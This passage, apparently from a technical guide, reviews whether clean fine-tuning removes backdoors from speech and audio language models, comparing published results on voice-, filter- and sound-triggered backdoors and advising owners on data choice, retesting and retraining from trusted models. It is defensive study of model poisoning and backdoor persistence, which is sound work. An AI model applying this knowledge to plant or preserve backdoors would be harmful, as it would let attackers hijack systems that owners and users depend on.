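Pruning can reach the limit without removing the backdoor, as happened with the shared backdoor in the example. The assessor should therefore test the candidate triggers again on the pruned model, using the untriggered target rate as the control. It also helps to prune several practice models in exactly the same way, each with a different known trigger. If pruning disables a whistle trigger but not a phase trigger, the owner knows that a backdoor with a phase trigger could still be in the real model.

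## Retraining a backdoored model on clean speech

Clean fine-tuning means training a suspect model further on recordings that the owner believes to be unpoisoned. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger. Pruning can only switch neurons off, but further training can adjust any of the network's weights (the numbers it learns), including those it uses for ordinary speech. In published tests on speech, the results range from complete removal of the backdoor to almost no effect, sometimes within one study.

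### What clean recordings can change

A poisoned training set teaches two things at once. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\rho$ for the poisoning rate, training minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the model labels clean speech correctly, and the second is low when it gives the attacker's output for triggered speech. Clean fine-tuning drops the second term. Nothing rewards the backdoor any more, but nothing penalises it either. One small training step changes the trigger loss by about

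$$\Delta L_{\text{trigger}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{trigger}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step and each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The backdoor weakens only if the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, so that doing better on clean speech happens to make the trigger work less well. If the model already labels its clean recordings correctly and confidently, $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero and very little changes.

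Suppose a speech recogniser chooses between "stop" and "open". For a recording of "stop", it computes a score $z = -4 + wt$, where $t$ is how strongly the recording activates the trigger feature and $w = 10$ is the weight that implements the backdoor. The probability of "open" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the recording is correctly labelled "stop", the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $pt$.

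| Recording, correctly labelled "stop" | $t$ | Probability of "open" | Gradient for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Ordinary speech that slightly activates the feature | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Speech with the trigger | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The first recording would leave $w$ at 10 no matter how often the company trained on it. The second would lower $w$ very slowly. The third recording's gradient is about 210 times as large as the second's, so a few triggered recordings with correct labels can lower $w$ more than a large collection of ordinary speech.

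Many training programs also shrink every weight, even idle ones, slightly at each step. But with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a common shrinkage setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would reduce $w$ by only 0.1%.

### Conflicting results

Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned ECAPA-TDNN models that contained GDBack, their all-pass filter backdoor, for 50 epochs on a random 5% of the clean training recordings. The attack success rate had been above 94% on both LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. After fine-tuning, it fell only slightly on LibriSpeech and stayed largely unchanged on VoxCeleb1.

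Fifty passes over 5% of the data equal 2.5 passes over all of it. The original training took 30 passes, so with the same batch size, the repair had about a twelfth as many updates. The network had probably already learned to label these recordings confidently, because they came from its own training set. On LibriSpeech, clean accuracy barely moved, as one would expect if the weights hardly changed. On VoxCeleb1, clean accuracy gradually improved, so some weights must have changed without disabling the backdoor.

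Fine-tuning had a larger effect on Huang and colleagues' timbre leakage backdoors. They fine-tuned two command recognisers on 10% of the clean data, and attack success fell from about 98% to 99% at the start to just above 45% at the end. They conclude that the attack can largely withstand fine-tuning, although it may have lost about half of its effect. FlowMur has no comparable result because Lan and colleagues did not retrain their pruned models.

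*You Are the Trigger* studies a backdoor that one person's ordinary voice activates. Retraining two backdoored models on the same three sets of clean speech gave opposite results. One set was VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches that the attack had not used. The other two came from VoxCeleb, the collection of online video speech that supplied the target's recordings, and only one of them included the target. The table gives attack success rates.

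| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Retraining on any of the three sets removed or nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, even when the set didn't include the target's voice. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, retraining on VoxPopuli lowered the average from about 46% to 32%, but most of the drop came from Patel's recordings. The percentages are consistent with tests on 177 recordings of Patel and 116 of Watts. If those counts are right, retraining on VoxPopuli stopped the backdoor on only six of Watts's recordings, which could be chance.

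Before retraining, the untriggered target rate of the Qwen models, meaning how often they wrote the attacker's phrase for other people's recordings, was 2.5% when Patel was the target and 5.0% when Watts was. Patel's 2.8% after retraining is therefore close to the ordinary rate of false activations, while Watts's 30.2% shows that the backdoor still works. *You Are the Trigger* states in its limitations section that the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning, which is true of Whisper-medium but contradicts the Qwen results.

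The last column shows the case in the invented example where the recording contains the trigger and has its correct label. When the trigger is a person's voice, correctly transcribed speech from that person is both clean and triggered data. Retraining on this speech removed the backdoor from both models for both targets.

### Old and new data for one encoder

*Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining on clean data from the original dataset with retraining on clean data from a new one. The paper is an earlier version of *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, the study that poisoned separate components of an audio language model. The team started with a system whose encoder was poisoned so that a typewriter click made the model call any emotion "angry". They retrained either the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers or all of them, using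 clean data from either CREMA-D, the collection of acted emotions on which they had planted the backdoor, or IEMOCAP, another collection of emotional speech.

| Retraining | Attack success rate, CREMA-D | Clean accuracy, CREMA-D | Attack success rate, IEMOCAP | Clean accuracy, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.85% | 53.05% | 43.61% | 19.83% |
| CREMA-D, 15 layers | 95.44% | 69.02% | 15.35% | 7.17% |
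| CREMA-D, all layers | 19.12% | 69.15% | 11.49% | 14.03% |
| IEMOCAP, 15 layers | 16.13% | 21.10% | 11.43% | 44.73% |
| IEMOCAP, all layers | 20.57% | 22.68% | 13.92% | 56.54% |

Models without a backdoor assigned the attacker's target label to about 13% to 14% of untriggered recordings in these collections. Retraining on IEMOCAP brought attack success on IEMOCAP down to that level, and clean accuracy there was close to the 49.47% of an unpoisoned model. But clean accuracy on CREMA-D fell to little more than the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. Retraining removed the backdoor but also most of the model's ability to recognise emotions in the original speech, so it would suit only an owner who wanted to use the system on the new kind of speech instead.

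There is good reason to doubt the apparent best result, that retraining all layers on CREMA-D removed the backdoor and kept the accuracy. Both of its CREMA-D figures, 19.12% and 69.15%, also appear elsewhere in the paper as the results of a different experiment, which reused a poisoned connector. The clean accuracy of 53.05% in the first row seems misplaced too, since the paper's component results give 67.44% for the same system.

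The design of the attack adds to the doubt. By default, the poisoned training changed only the last 15 layers of the encoder, and retraining those same layers left attack success at 95.44%. It would be surprising if the backdoor disappeared when the team also retrained nine layers that the attack hadn't changed. This is possible, because changing the early layers alters what the later ones receive, but an owner shouldn't rely on this result until somebody repeats it.

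### Which explanations the experiments separate

A backdoor might be harder to remove if the model learned it during its original training, because the rest of the network developed alongside it, but the evidence is mixed. Attackers planted GDBack and the timbre leakage backdoors during the main training, and these survived retraining. They planted the Whisper backdoor during fine-tuning, and it disappeared. However, they also used fine-tuning to plant the backdoors in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and the emotion encoder, and both survived some of the retraining. None of these studies planted the same trigger in the same network at both stages, so early planting may still make removal harder.

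The choice of clean data affects how well retraining works. When the same 15 encoder layers were retrained, the emotion attack still succeeded 95.44% of the time after training on the old data and 16.13% after training on the new data. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, though, the less familiar data was less effective.

These results may be compatible. A model makes few errors on recordings it has already learned, so retraining on them hardly changes its weights. Recordings that are very different from the triggered speech can cause large changes, but perhaps in weights that the backdoor doesn't use. The best clean data would then be new to the model and similar to the speech in which the trigger appears. Neither team measured which weights changed, and the amount of training may have differed between collections, so this is only a plausible explanation. New data also doesn't always remove a backdoor.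 The encoder backdoors that Yun and colleagues planted kept working after fine-tuning for nine different tasks.

Differences in learning rate could explain much of the conflict, but none of the four teams reports the rate it used for clean fine-tuning. In the step formula, halving the learning rate $\eta$ halves the effect of each step. *You Are the Trigger* trained its backdoored model for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Clean training at a similar rate and for a similar length could plausibly remove the backdoor, while a run with a much lower rate or far fewer steps might leave it in place.

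Model size alone does little to explain how much of a backdoor survives retraining. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B is larger than Whisper-medium and kept more of its backdoor, but ECAPA-TDNN is far smaller than either and kept nearly all of GDBack. The two larger models also differ in design and in how the attackers prepared them. Comparing small, medium and large versions of Whisper would better isolate the effect of size, but the team retrained only the medium one.

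The evidence on which parts to update is also weak. On CREMA-D, the comparison between updating 15 layers and updating all layers depends on the doubtful row. On IEMOCAP, both choices removed the backdoor.

A separate experiment in *You Are the Trigger* may help explain why the Whisper backdoor was so fragile. The team took 16 recordings of Judi Dench that activated the backdoor in one Whisper-medium model but not in a second, trained differently. They then replaced the output of a single encoder layer in the first model with the same layer's output from the second. Replacing the output of any one layer from layer 7 onward stopped the first model from producing the attacker's phrase. The backdoor seems to have needed a chain of layers, so retraining may have needed to disturb only one of them. The team did not report the same test on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which could have shown whether the surviving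 backdoor depended less on any one layer.

### Choosing clean recordings

Xiong and colleagues could pick clean recordings from their training set because they knew which ones they had poisoned. An owner doesn't know which recordings are poisoned, and a random 5% of a suspect training set will contain them at about the same rate as the whole set. Training on them would continue to teach the model the backdoor.

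New recordings are safer if the owner controls who makes and labels them. The owner should never transcribe them with the suspect model. If that model has a backdoor tied to an executive's voice, it will label everything the executive says with the attacker's phrase. A model from an independent source can transcribe the recordings if someone checks a sample by ear.

Huang and colleagues trained models to learn new backdoors quickly, then added another during fine-tuning with only 250 to 280 poisoned recordings. The new backdoor's attack success rate was 97.07% to 98.53%. An owner who fine-tunes such a model on unchecked data could remove one backdoor and install another.

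The recordings should include as many plausible triggers as possible, always with the correct labels. For a transcription model, this means speech from the people an attacker would most likely target. For other triggers, the owner can add everyday sounds to clean recordings or change their pitch, pace or voice, and keep the original labels. In speaker identification, a converted voice may no longer sound like the person on the label, so that change is best left out. This approach works only if the guesses cover the actual trigger. GDBack responds only to filters close to its own, so a few filtered copies would probably not include a close enough match.

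The published tests do not establish how much clean speech is enough. Five per cent of the training set was too little to remove the GDBack backdoor under one set of conditions, but it might have been enough with a higher learning rate or more varied speech. The number of updates is a better measure of retraining than the number of epochs, because an epoch over a small set contains few updates. Owners can start with the learning rate from the model's original training or fine-tuning and raise it until accuracy on clean speech begins to fall.

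### Checking the retrained model

After retraining, as after pruning, the assessor should repeat the trigger tests, using speech that resembles the original training data. After 15 layers of the emotion encoder were retrained on CREMA-D, the attack success rate was 95.44% on CREMA-D but only 15.35% on IEMOCAP, so an assessor who tested only on unfamiliar speech would have missed the backdoor.

Testers should also measure clean accuracy on both the old and the new kinds of speech, again separately for each word or speaker, because a lower attack success rate doesn't mean retraining worked if the model can no longer do its task.

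If the trigger is unknown, the assessor can still test whether the retraining is strong enough. One way is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model, then retrain the copy exactly as planned for the real model. If the planted backdoor survives, the retraining is too weak. Its removal is less conclusive, because the real backdoor may have been present from the start of training and may be harder to remove. Testing the retraining on models poisoned from the start would cover that case, if the owner has the resources to train them.

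Xiong and colleagues list several stronger forms of retraining, including adversarial unlearning, which searches for changes that mislead the model and then trains it to ignore them. They tested none of these on GDBack. Adversarial unlearning would have to search for filters as well as added sounds, for the same reason that Neural Cleanse failed to find this trigger.

### When to start again from a trusted model

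Training a new model is safer than fine-tuning when the owner doesn't know the trigger and a missed backdoor could let an attacker into a bank account or move money. Fine-tuning on clean speech starts from the attacker's weights and depends on the new data to change the right ones. A new model has no backdoor to remove, as long as nobody has tampered with its starting weights or training data.

The right starting point for retraining depends on which stages of training the attacker could access. If only the fine-tuning is suspect, the owner can return to the last trusted version of the model and repeat the fine-tuning with checked data. This need not take much compute. The speaker-activated attack on Whisper took 10,000 steps of 16 recordings each, and a clean fine-tuning run of the same length would use about the same amount.

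If the original training data is suspect, the owner has to clean or replace it before training again from random weights, because training a new model on the same data would recreate the backdoor. Removing most of the poisoned recordings may not be enough, since some verifiers in the *MASTERKEY* tests learned the trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%. For a command recogniser or a speaker identification model, checking the data will probably take more effort than training the model.

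Few owners can retrain a large transcription or audio language model from scratch, but they can replace it with a published model from another source or replace only the suspect component. In the system that Fortier and colleagues studied, replacing the component would usually mean installing a trusted encoder, then training a new connector and new language model adapters (small sets of added weights) on clean speech. Keeping the old connector and adapters would be risky because each could carry some of the backdoor by itself.

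The owner can check a replacement model by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. A match means that nobody has altered the file since the publisher calculated the code. The publisher's own training data could still have been poisoned, so the replacement also has to pass the same trigger tests as the model it replaces.
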